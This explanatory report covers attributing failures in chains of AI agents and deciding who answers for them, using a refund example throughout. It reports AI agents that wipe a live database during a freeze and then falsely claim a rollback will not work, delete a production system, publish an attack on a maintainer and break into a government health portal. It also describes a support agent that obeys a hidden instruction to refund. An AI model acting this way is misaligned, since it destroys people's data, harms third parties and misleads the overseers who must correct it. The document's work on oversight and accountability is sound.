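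Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful about checking agents' actions, with 70% often approving them without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Heavier use of agents could explain both the awareness and the lack of close review, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported.

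Reviewers of finished code may also become less strict with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' contributions to public software projects over seven months in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The researchers could not rule out that the agents' code had improved. But approval of human contributions to the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

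This evidence supports asking for approval rarely and giving the reviewer something specific to examine. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. The shop could let small, routine refunds through once they pass the rules, and send an employee only the larger or unusual ones. The request should include Dana's original message and the order record as well as the refund amount.

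An approval can also involve less human checking than its record suggests. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes an engineer at a financial technology start-up who used review agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve. The company's records showed this whole process as a single approval by a person. Someone who checks only what the agents found can easily miss whatever the agents overlooked.

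## Can investigators tell which agent caused a failure?

Investigators can often identify the agent that caused a failed run, but they identify the exact step less often. On the most widely used test, a leading method from October 2026 picks the right agent 72% of the time and the right step 53%. In the longest runs, it finds the right step only 17% of the time. Some failures have no single cause, and sometimes the agent that erred could not have done better.

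An investigator also has to notice that something went wrong. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for groups of agents, 75% of failures were silent, meaning they didn't trigger an explicit system failure. Dana's refund to a closed card is a silent failure too, because the shop's records all show it as "paid".

### The decisive error

Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step that caused a failed run. Most researchers follow Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who introduced the automated version of this task. They look for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let $\tau^{(i)}$ be the run that would have followed if step $i$ had been correct, and let $Z$ be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The decisive step is then

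$$i^* = \min\{\, i : Z(\tau^{(i)}) = 0 \,\},$$

and the responsible agent is the one that took it.

Suppose the intake agent copies the kettle's delivery date as 21 March instead of 21 April. The policy agent compares this with Dana's complaint of 3 May, counts 43 days and refuses the refund. Dana would have got her money if the intake agent had copied the right date, or if the policy agent had approved the refund anyway. Choosing the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome puts the failure on the intake agent. This seems fair because the policy agent applied the thirty-day limit correctly to the date it had.

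Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, which instead searches for the first step from which a run can't recover. In the shop example, that step is also the intake agent's mistake, because the policy agent can't open the order record. If the policy agent could open the record, the run could still recover after the wrong date, and the unrecoverable step would be the refusal. Two investigators using different criteria can therefore blame different agents for the same run, even if both read the log correctly.

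### Testing a cause by replay

The definition refers to a run that never took place. Investigators can try to produce that run through counterfactual replay, in which they restore the system to its state just before a step, substitute a corrected action and let the agents continue.

A single replay is weak evidence because a model's output depends partly on chance. Suppose that correcting the right step would make 95% of replays succeed, but that 60% would succeed even without a correction. One success fits either explanation quite well. Nineteen successes in twenty replays are much stronger evidence, since without a real effect a result at least that good would occur only about once in 2,000 attempts. The quantity to estimate is

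$$\Delta_i = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{step } i \text{ unchanged}) - P(\text{failure} \mid \text{step } i \text{ corrected}),$$

so the investigator also needs replays in which nothing has changed.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that doesn't require a corrected action. It has the agent take the same step again many times, then reports how often the run ends badly, with a confidence interval. In one demonstration, a support agent obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message to issue a full refund. The software identifies the cause as the decision to refund, one step before the call to `issue_refund`.

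Repeating an early step also repeats everything after it, which can make a harmless step look important. If the agent makes the bad decision at step 3, repeating the process from step 1 gives it another chance to decide correctly. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which repeating still has a clear effect. This rule identified the right step in an artificial three-step model with a known cause, but a real chain of agents would be a much harder test.

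Replay also requires an accurate copy of the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with 24 saved states of an environment in which tools fail at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the current position in the random number sequence. Restoring that position too made all the copies match the original.

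An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have wrongly concluded that the replay was exact. The differences never changed the final grade in this experiment, and a fixed script replaced the language model, so it is unclear how much such differences would matter when identifying the agent that caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no report of a measured match with the original run for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

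The outputs of models on a company's servers vary even at temperature 0, a setting meant to select the most likely token every time, because rounding in the calculations can depend on how many requests the server handles together. Replaying Dana's case would also need a test copy of the payment system, because each replay could otherwise send her another refund.

### The Who&When experiments

The main test for attribution methods is Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed group with an orchestrator and agents for browsing the web and reading files. The other 126 come from teams that software assembled.

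Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step by reading the logs, not by replaying the runs. They discussed uncertain cases until they agreed, then checked one another's labels. This took 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per run. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Many runs contained mistakes by several agents, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that judging which was most serious can be subjective. A method's answer can therefore differ from the label and still have a reasonable explanation.

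The researchers tested three ways of using a language model as the investigator:

- **Whole log at once:** the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops when it sees a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

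With GPT-4o and without the correct answer to the task, the results were:

| Method | Agent, automatic teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, automatic teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

The paper's headline accuracies, 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log at once gave the first figure, and going step by step gave the second. Each is an average over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer. For the automatic teams, all three methods did worse than random guessing at finding the step when they lacked the correct answer. Guessing was a fairly strong baseline there because those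 runs had at most ten steps.

The methods were more useful for finding patterns over many runs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often caused failures in Magentic-One. The shop could perhaps use such a method to learn that its intake agent causes the most failures, even if the method often picked the wrong agent in individual cases like Dana's.

### Have later methods solved the problem?

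*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR conference in 2026) used replay to create training data. For each failed run, the model DeepSeek-R1 proposed a correction to the first step, and the agents continued from there. If the run still failed, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a correction to the second step, and so on until a run succeeded. The researchers also added errors to successful runs. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on more than 2,000 examples to find the decisive step from the log alone.

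The published procedure tries each correction once, so lucky replays can produce wrong labels. Suppose five harmless steps precede the real error, and an unchanged run would succeed on 10% of replays. The chance that the search stops too early is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

DeepSeek-R1 also had access to the correct answer when it wrote the corrections. Its instructions were to fix only the local mistake, but any hint of the answer in a correction could have made an early step look decisive.

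*Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) describes ECHO, a method that needs no training. It keeps the steps near the one under examination in full and condenses the more distant ones. Three copies of a model then analyse the run with different instructions, such as to be conservative or sceptical, and vote with weights based on their confidence.

Several methods from late 2026 first work out which steps used information from earlier ones. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces how each suspicious step affected the rest of the run and assesses whether correcting it would have led to success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method, EMFA, which also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same failed action. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines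 handoffs and checks whether the receiving agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error.

Better models alone have also brought progress. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly asked several recent models to identify the decisive step.

All the methods in the table below were tested on Who&When without the correct answer. Where a paper gives separate results for the two parts of the dataset, the table combines them, weighted by the number of runs in each.

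| Method | Model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 24% | 14% |
| Whole log at once, Zhang, Yin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 52% | 10% |
| ECHO, Banerjee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 27% |
| AgenTracer, Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B with extra training | 64% | 32% |
| EMFA, Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 69% | 45% |
| BLADE, Guo and colleagues | Jev | 64% | 47% |
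| DeFA, Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 72% | 53% |
| Direct question, Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 46% |

The percentages for Opus 5 cover only 91 runs, about half the dataset, so its row is not strictly comparable with the others. ECHO found the right step about 29% of the time when given the correct answer, little different from its result without it. AgenTracer improved from 37% to 43% on the automatic teams but stayed at 21% on Magentic-One.

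EMFA's result suggests that a careful procedure can help an older model a great deal. But Opus 5 did about as well as EMFA when it answered the question directly, so it isn't clear how much these procedures would help the newest models.

Exact accuracy can also exaggerate the differences between methods. When Deng and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 the whole log at once, it found the labelled step in only 17.9% of runs. But it came within one step in 46.7% of runs and within three steps in 68.5%, compared with 57.1% and 71.7% for DeFA. The difference may not matter much to a developer who plans to read that part of the log anyway. An automatic system that penalises or replaces an agent would need more precision, because the neighbouring step may belong to a different agent.

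Accuracy is much higher on artificial errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs. To produce each one, the dataset's makers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, injected one error and kept the result if the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). The cause is therefore known without expert judgement. On Magentic-One, BLADE found 80.9% of these injected errors but only 31.0% of the decisive steps in natural failures. Some of the gap arises because many of the natural runs are long, but injected errors may also be easier to spot than an agent's own. An accuracy of 80% on injected errors is therefore a poor guide to how well a method would explain the shop's real failures.

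### When two errors each suffice

The definition of a decisive error is hard to apply to runs with two independent errors. Suppose the intake agent does not mention that Dana's card is closed, and the payment agent enters £3.90 instead of £39. The refund succeeds only if Dana receives the full amount on a card she can use.

| Error corrected | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither | £3.90 goes to the closed card |
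| Intake agent's only | £3.90 goes to her new card |
| Payment agent's only | £39 goes to the closed card |
| Both | £39 goes to her new card |

Each error is enough to make the refund fail, so correcting only one doesn't turn failure into success. No step meets the definition, so the formula for $i^*$ yields no step.

A different reading of the definition gives a different answer. Guo and colleagues say that the steps before the correction stay the same while later execution adjusts. If "adjusts" means that the later agents also act correctly, fixing the intake agent's error is enough, and that agent gets all the blame because it acted first. Actually replaying the run also tends to put the blame on the intake agent. If the payment agent misplaces the decimal point in one run out of twenty, 95% of replays succeed once the intake agent's error is fixed. Correcting the payment agent never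 helps, because the card details are already missing by the time it acts. But if a badly written tool description makes the payment agent misplace the decimal point every time, neither correction alone makes the replay succeed, so neither agent gets the blame.

*DCFA* (2026) amends the definition for cases where no single correction would prevent the failure, and chooses the correction that reduces the failure most. If the failure is measured by how much money Dana can use, the intake agent is responsible, because correcting it gives her £3.90 more and correcting the payment agent gives her nothing more. If the only outcomes are success and failure, the two agents are still tied.

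#### Dividing the blame

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, can divide the blame between agents. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the run fails when only the errors in the set $S$ remain, and 0 if it succeeds. An agent's share is the average change that its error makes over every order in which the errors could enter. For the intake agent, numbered 1, and the payment agent, numbered 2,

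$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big] = \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12.$$

By the same calculation, the payment agent's share is also half.

Half each is a reasonable division of blame, but the shop can't tell from it which agents to fix. Suppose instead that the run fails only when both agents err, for example because one wrongly approves the other's mistake. Then $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ are both 0, and each agent's share is again half. Here fixing either agent would prevent the failure, whereas with Dana's refund the shop has to fix both.

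Shah tested the method on an artificial run that failed only if two steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps blame scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and a third step a score near zero. The scores added up to 0.909, against a true value of 0.91. But the number of combinations of steps doubles with each added step, so a run of twenty steps has more than a million. Each combination needs many replays, so Shah's software examines only a sample of them.

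Triantafyllou and colleagues (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared several ways of dividing blame among cooperating agents. They found that under the Shapley value, an agent could perform better and still not be blamed less. The Banzhaf index, which gives every combination of the other agents equal weight, can assign too much blame. For example, if three policy agents vote and all are wrong, each one's error changes the majority only when exactly one of the other two is also wrong. This happens in two of the four possible combinations of the others being right or wrong, so each agent gets a blame of ½ and the total is 1½ for a single failure. Their own method avoids these two problems but assigns too little blame to account for the whole failure. No method they studied had every property they wanted, so choosing one is partly a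 decision about fairness. Courts also have their own rules for proving causation.

### The cause may be in the design

Even correctly identifying which agent caused a failure within a run may not show what the shop should change. In the original closed-card case, telling the intake agent to be more careful wouldn't help, because its form had no field for payment details. DeFA partly accounts for this by checking whether a correct alternative was feasible at a given step. Barrak's rule, by contrast, would assign the fault to the first agent in any chain where every agent was wrong.

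Permissions can create the same problem. If the payment agent refunds £390 for Dana's £39 kettle, the trace correctly shows that the agent entered the wrong amount. But the shop had meant to limit the agent to £50 per order. If somebody had raised that limit to £500, the agent's mistake would still be the cause within the run, and the higher limit would be the cause in the design.

To test whether the design caused the failure, the shop has to change the design and run many cases. It could add a field for payment details, replay a few hundred past refunds on a test system and see how many more succeed. A replay that changes one step of Dana's run can't show whether the new form would help other customers or cause new mistakes.

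Counting failures can also mislead if the shop ignores how often each agent takes part. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions. The instructions arrived in a response from an outside service in 84.6% of the tasks, so the fact that they arrived that way in 84.9% of the runs where the attack succeeded is little evidence against outside services. If the payment agent appears in 90% of the shop's failed refunds, the shop needs to know how often that agent appears in successful refunds before blaming it.

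### What a trace has to record

An investigator can only examine or replay what the shop has kept. For each handoff, a useful trace would include:

| Record | What it could settle in Dana's case |
|---|---|
| The exact message, with its sender, receiver and time | Whether the payment agent learned that her card was closed |
| The receiver's full input, including instructions, tools and retrieved notes | Whether the policy agent read an outdated policy page |
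| The model's version and settings | Whether a replay uses the same agent |
| Every tool call and its unedited result | Whether the payment system returned "paid", "pending" or "timeout" |
| Permissions and human approvals | Whether the agent could have acted differently, and who allowed the payment |
| The state of databases, memory and random-number sequences | Whether a replay starts from the same situation |

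Zheng and colleagues cite the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) as evidence that access to complete traces can substantially improve attribution. About half the failures in that benchmark came from agents that browsed the web, edited code or otherwise interacted with the outside world, so raw tool results are especially important to keep.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for AI agents. It divides a trace into timed records called spans, which share an identifier so that an investigator can see which operation started which. The conventions define spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent and running a tool, with fields such as the agent's name, the model and the number of tokens. The conventions do not record instructions or messages by default, because these can be large and contain personal data. With these defaults, the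 shop could tell that its payment agent ran after its policy agent, but not that the sentence about the card was missing.

The US standards agency NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry standards and open protocols for agents, along with research on their security and identity. It does not itself provide a trace format that the shop could install. Its work on identity is relevant here because ordinary logs often show that an agent such as "payment-agent" made a refund, but not which company ran that agent or who had authorised it.

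Proposals for signed delegation would use digital signatures to record who authorised each agent and what it may do. For example, a shop would sign a statement that a particular agent may refund up to £50 for order 48213 before midnight. The payment provider could then check that the statement came from the shop and that nobody had altered it. If the agent passed the job to another agent, it would attach a further signed statement with the same limits or narrower ones. An investigator could follow these statements back to the principal, in this case the shop.

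Signed delegation can show who authorised an action and within what limits, but not whether the decision was right. If the policy agent approves a refund because it has the wrong delivery date, every signature in the chain can still be genuine. Investigators still need the messages and tool results to find the error.

### Privacy, storage and records held by others

Full traces take up extra space because each input to an agent repeats most of the previous one. If each of fifty steps adds 1,000 tokens, saving every input in full takes 1,275,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for saving only the additions. The additions are enough if investigators can rebuild each input exactly, including any summaries that replaced older text. Saved copies of databases can take up much more space than the text.

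A full trace also contains personal data, such as Dana's address, her complaint and perhaps her photographs. Data protection law limits how long the shop can keep these, and a customer may ask for their deletion before anyone discovers a mistake. The shop can restrict access and store the sensitive text separately from the list of events. It can also keep a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a record, to detect any later change to a surviving copy. But the shop can't recover Dana's message from the hash, so once it deletes the message it can no longer replay that part of the run.

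When another company runs part of the chain, the shop may not have the full trace. If the kettle manufacturer's warranty agent wrongly rejects a claim, the shop can replay its own agents with the claim accepted instead. If Dana gets her refund in the replay, the shop has good evidence that the rejection mattered, but it can't tell whether the manufacturer's agent misread the photograph, searched an outdated database or relied on a third company's agent.

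A common trace identifier would help the companies match their records if both had kept them. The manufacturer could still refuse to share its records, which may contain trade secrets or other customers' data. To get access, the shop would need a contract agreed before the failure, a court order, or one of the proposed laws on compulsory logging.

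## Who should answer for what a chain of agents does?

A person or organisation should answer for what a chain of agents does, even when investigators trace a failure to one agent, because an agent has no money to pay compensation and nothing to lose. For a customer like Dana, the company she dealt with should usually answer first, then recover what it can from the companies whose agents it used. This works only if she learns that something went wrong and can find out who ran the agents. In two documented cases from 2026, the people affected lacked one of these two pieces of information.

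### Four meanings of "responsible"

In the earlier case, the intake agent copied the kettle's delivery date as 21 March instead of 21 April, so the shop wrongly refused Dana a refund. The agent caused the refusal in the same sense that a cracked seal causes a kettle to leak.

Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. A manager who knew that the agent often misread dates and launched it anyway deserves blame. If the shop had tested the agent carefully and found no such errors, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Accountability is the duty to explain the outcome and bear consequences for it, and the shop has that duty either way. Legal liability is separate from both and depends on what a court can order the shop or its suppliers to do.

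In the seminar slides *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*, Giessler (2026) takes four conditions for accountability from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causation, knowledge, freedom to choose and intention. These conditions suit blame better than accountability. The shop didn't know about the wrong date and meant no harm, but it still owes Dana her money and an explanation.

An agent can generate an explanation too, but that doesn't make it accountable. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a coding agent on the Replit platform that wiped a live database during a freeze on changes. When its user, Jason Lemkin, asked whether he could recover the data, the agent falsely replied that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself. It was Replit's chief executive who announced corrective measures, such as keeping development separate from live systems.

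Medsker and Virmani blame some of the confusion on the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without direction at every step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral laws. When a company attributes a failure to "autonomous behaviour", it can sound as if the system were autonomous in the philosophers' sense. Medsker and Virmani recommend that incident reports name the human decisions that gave the agent its permissions, which is sensible advice for the shop too.

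### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). On a common view, people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Many people contribute to what a large organisation does, and each knows about and controls only a part. Nobody therefore meets the condition for the outcome as a whole, so nobody seems to be to blame for it.

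The conclusion follows only if responsibility for an outcome must belong to one person who controlled all of it, which is false in ordinary cases. Two thieves who carry off a piano are each responsible for the theft, although neither could have lifted it alone. Thompson himself rejected the conclusion and held that officials remain personally responsible for their own contributions.

The thieves had a shared plan, but the people behind a faulty chain may each have made a reasonable decision. In the closed-card case, one developer designed the intake form without a field for payment details. Another kept customers' own words away from the payment agent to protect it from fraudsters. A manager then launched the chain without testing what happens when a customer changes cards. The manager has the most to answer for, because it was her job to ask how the parts would work together.

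Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without accepting liability for it. Her examples included the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Her barriers also apply to agents. For example, a shop that tells Dana "the model hallucinated" treats a bug as inevitable and blames the computer.

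### The responsibility gap

With many hands, there are too many candidates for blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with machines that learn, there may be none:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine meets this condition, since its behaviour follows from its design and the way people use it.
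3. A machine that learns during use can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted.
4. Neither of them is therefore responsible for that behaviour.
5. The machine is not a moral agent, so it isn't responsible either.

Most deployed agents run on models with fixed weights, but an agent's memory and the material it retrieves can make it just as hard to predict. So the argument still applies to these agents if its premises are true.

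The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputes the claim about control in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He argues that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and can be responsible because they are in command. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technology, so an unpredictable machine need not fall outside our usual ways of holding one another to account.

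Both replies fit the shop fairly well. It can estimate how many refunds will go wrong, though not which ones. If its agent handles 98% of refunds correctly and the shop processes 5,000 a year, the agent will get about 100 wrong. The shop can set money aside, cap payments and give customers a way to complain. Someone who knows about a risk, chooses to take it and can limit the damage has enough control to be accountable when things go wrong.

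The replies are less convincing about blame. If the shop tested carefully, supervised properly and still met a kind of failure that nobody had reason to expect, perhaps no one deserves blame. This gap is real but narrow, and it also exists without computers. A careful driver whose brakes fail without warning may be blameless, but people still expect the driver to stop and help.

### When nobody chose the combination

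A chain can weaken the argument that people should answer for a system because they chose it. In the earlier warranty example, the shop's policy agent picks the manufacturer's agent from a registry, which passes Dana's photograph to an assessment agent at a third company. Each company chose its own agent, but no person chose to combine the three.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposed framework from Google DeepMind, describes one way that harm can pass through such a chain. It borrows the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that people carry out without questioning them. An agent similarly tends to comply unless a request breaks a firm rule. If Dana's photograph shows her address on a parcel, each agent may pass it on because sending a photograph of a kettle is an ordinary request, and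 her address may end up with a company she has never heard of.

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh examine a similar arrangement in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), where several companies supply data, models and services that together produce a result. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what one company can see of the others. The problem of many hands usually concerns people inside one organisation, whose managers can at least bring them together. A company in a supply chain can't do this beyond its horizon, because it doesn't know who is involved.

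Testing also becomes harder. If the shop's agent can choose among 20 warranty agents, and each of those can choose among 20 assessors, there are 400 combinations. The shop could not work out the failure rate of any combination from the agents' individual failure rates alone, because errors also arise at handoffs.

Even so, someone at the shop decided to let the policy agent choose its own partners, and the shop is responsible for that permission and the rules attached to it. It could restrict the agent to companies that staff have vetted, or forbid those companies from passing the work on without asking. A company that lets its agents form new combinations should accept accountability for the results in advance, because nobody will be able to review each combination beforehand.

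### The person who clicks "approve"

When many people contribute to a failure, blame can fall on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist M. C. Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and this person similarly takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over what the technology did. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little training.

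Medsker and Virmani apply the idea to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025, Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a service that shows customers their costs. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The company required two people to approve such changes, but had never extended the rule to changes made by agents.

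Narrower permissions would have prevented the failure, and an approval rule that covered agents probably would have too. Medsker and Virmani conclude that no human could have prevented it, but that is true only of the moments after Kiro started. The engineer may have had some control over the permissions, but the company set the approval rule, so calling the failure "user error" ignores the company's responsibility.

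An employee who approves refunds can end up in a similar position. If she handles 300 requests in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has 90 seconds for each. The screen shows "£39, damaged goods, within 30 days" but not Dana's message about her closed card. If she clicks "approve", the shop's records will show her name beside a mistake she couldn't have detected. Clearer requests don't guarantee careful review, since most people in Anthropic's test approved a plainly dangerous command.

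Not every approver should be excused. Medsker and Virmani name three requirements for genuine oversight, which can also be used to test whether blame is fair. The approver needs to know why the agent proposes the action, what data it used and whether anyone can undo the result. She needs time to consider this, and the software has to stop the action if she refuses. An employee who had all of that, saw that the card was closed and approved the payment anyway bears some responsibility. If any of it was missing, the shop should answer for the approval, because it designed the job.

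Tomašev and colleagues recommend adding "cognitive friction", such as asking approvers to give a reason, but only for critical or uncertain decisions. They also ask how many agents one person can reliably oversee, but don't give a number, which presumably varies a great deal with the task.

### One owner, several owners or shares

Under Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, humans remain ultimately accountable for agents, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. The government launched the framework in January 2026 as guidance for every organisation that deploys agents in the country. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, "making humans meaningfully accountable", technical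 controls, and helping end users to act responsibly.

This rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't settle which humans should answer. A shop that blamed every bad refund on the employee who approved it would also have a human to hold accountable. "Meaningfully" should therefore mean that the person or organisation that answers for an action had the power to prevent it or can at least repair the damage.

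#### One company answers for the whole chain

Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent in a chain should be accountable to the one that gave it the work, under the contract between them. If A gives work to B and B gives part of it to C, B must check C's work and answer to A for all of it. B "cannot absolve" itself by blaming C, but it can claim against C under their own contract. B delivers the result with signed statements about C's work, so A can check both B's own part and whether B checked C's.

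This arrangement is the most useful for Dana because she has to deal only with the shop. The shop's losses depend on its contracts. If the assessor wrongly rejects the warranty claim, for example, the shop might pay Dana £39 and recover it from the manufacturer. If the assessor's contract limits its liability to its 50p fee, the manufacturer bears the other £38.50. Signed statements also have limits, since the manufacturer could sign one without looking closely at the assessor's work.

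In a very long chain, a user can't reasonably check every agent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Their wording treats agents as if they could hold liability and put up money as a bond. In practice the money has to belong to a person or company, so a firebreak protects the user only if the contract names one that can pay.

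#### Each agent has its own owner

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a technical record that ties each agent to a responsible human. Each person and each agent has a digital identifier, and an ownership record links the two. The owner can then give the agent signed, temporary permissions, as in the earlier proposals for signed delegation.

Such a record quickly shows who owns an agent, provided that someone has verified the owner's identity. It is less helpful when the failure happens in a handoff between agents. If four companies owned the shop's four agents, each could show that its agent had followed instructions, and none would own the handoff that lost Dana's sentence about her card. Ownership records would also need to cover the connections between agents, for example by naming the company that put the agents together.

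#### Shares in proportion to control

It seems fairest for each party to answer for what it controlled. Medsker and Virmani take roughly this view, holding developers responsible for training and the original permissions, and deployers for the permissions an agent has in live use and for how people supervise it. They don't want liability to fall on the workers whose corrections prevent most failures, because these workers lack the authority to fix the underlying faults.

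Dividing responsibility can leave everyone with too little. Giessler attributes to the philosopher Luciano Floridi the idea of "responsibility evaporation", in which the developer, the operator and the user each have a share, but no share is large enough to matter. Suppose, for example, that a safety check costing £4,000 a year would prevent £10,000 of losses. If one company bore all the losses, it would save £6,000 by paying for the check. If four companies each bore a quarter, the check would save each of them only £2,500, so none would gain by paying for it alone. They could share the cost, but only if they knew about one another and could agree.

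Dividing losses according to control would avoid this problem. If only one company could install the check, it would bear all the losses that the check could prevent. But this requires knowing who controlled what, and current methods often identify the wrong step as the source of a failure, even with the full log. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) offers a formal way to divide blame for errors consistently among the agents in a chain, but a court or customer would still have to judge whether the division is fair.

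These arrangements can work together. The shop could answer to Dana in full and use a record of owners to find out which companies to approach. Those companies could then divide the cost among themselves according to how much control each had. Dana should not have to wait for her £39 while they settle who owes what.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the submission. Willison recounts that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him.

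Shambaugh tells the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his site, The Shamblog. He had no way to find out who ran the agent, so he analysed its public activity. It had worked for 59 hours without a break and published the 1,100-word attack on him eight hours into that run. The operator later came forward but stayed anonymous, calling the project a "social experiment". The agent used models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

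According to The Decoder, the operator apologised and denied commissioning the post or reading it before publication. The operator's messages to the agent were usually a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

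Accountability doesn't depend on which of these is true. Even by their own description, the operator let an agent publish without review, discouraged it from asking questions and kept it running for six days after the attack. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh quotes a comment from the agent's account claiming that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. That is wrong, because the operator could have withdrawn the agent's permission to publish or switched it off, and the account did go quiet after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown.

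### The Medicare breach

In the second case, everyone could identify the company involved. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent was running during training, on a model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

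Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed the notice to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI reported finding no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information.

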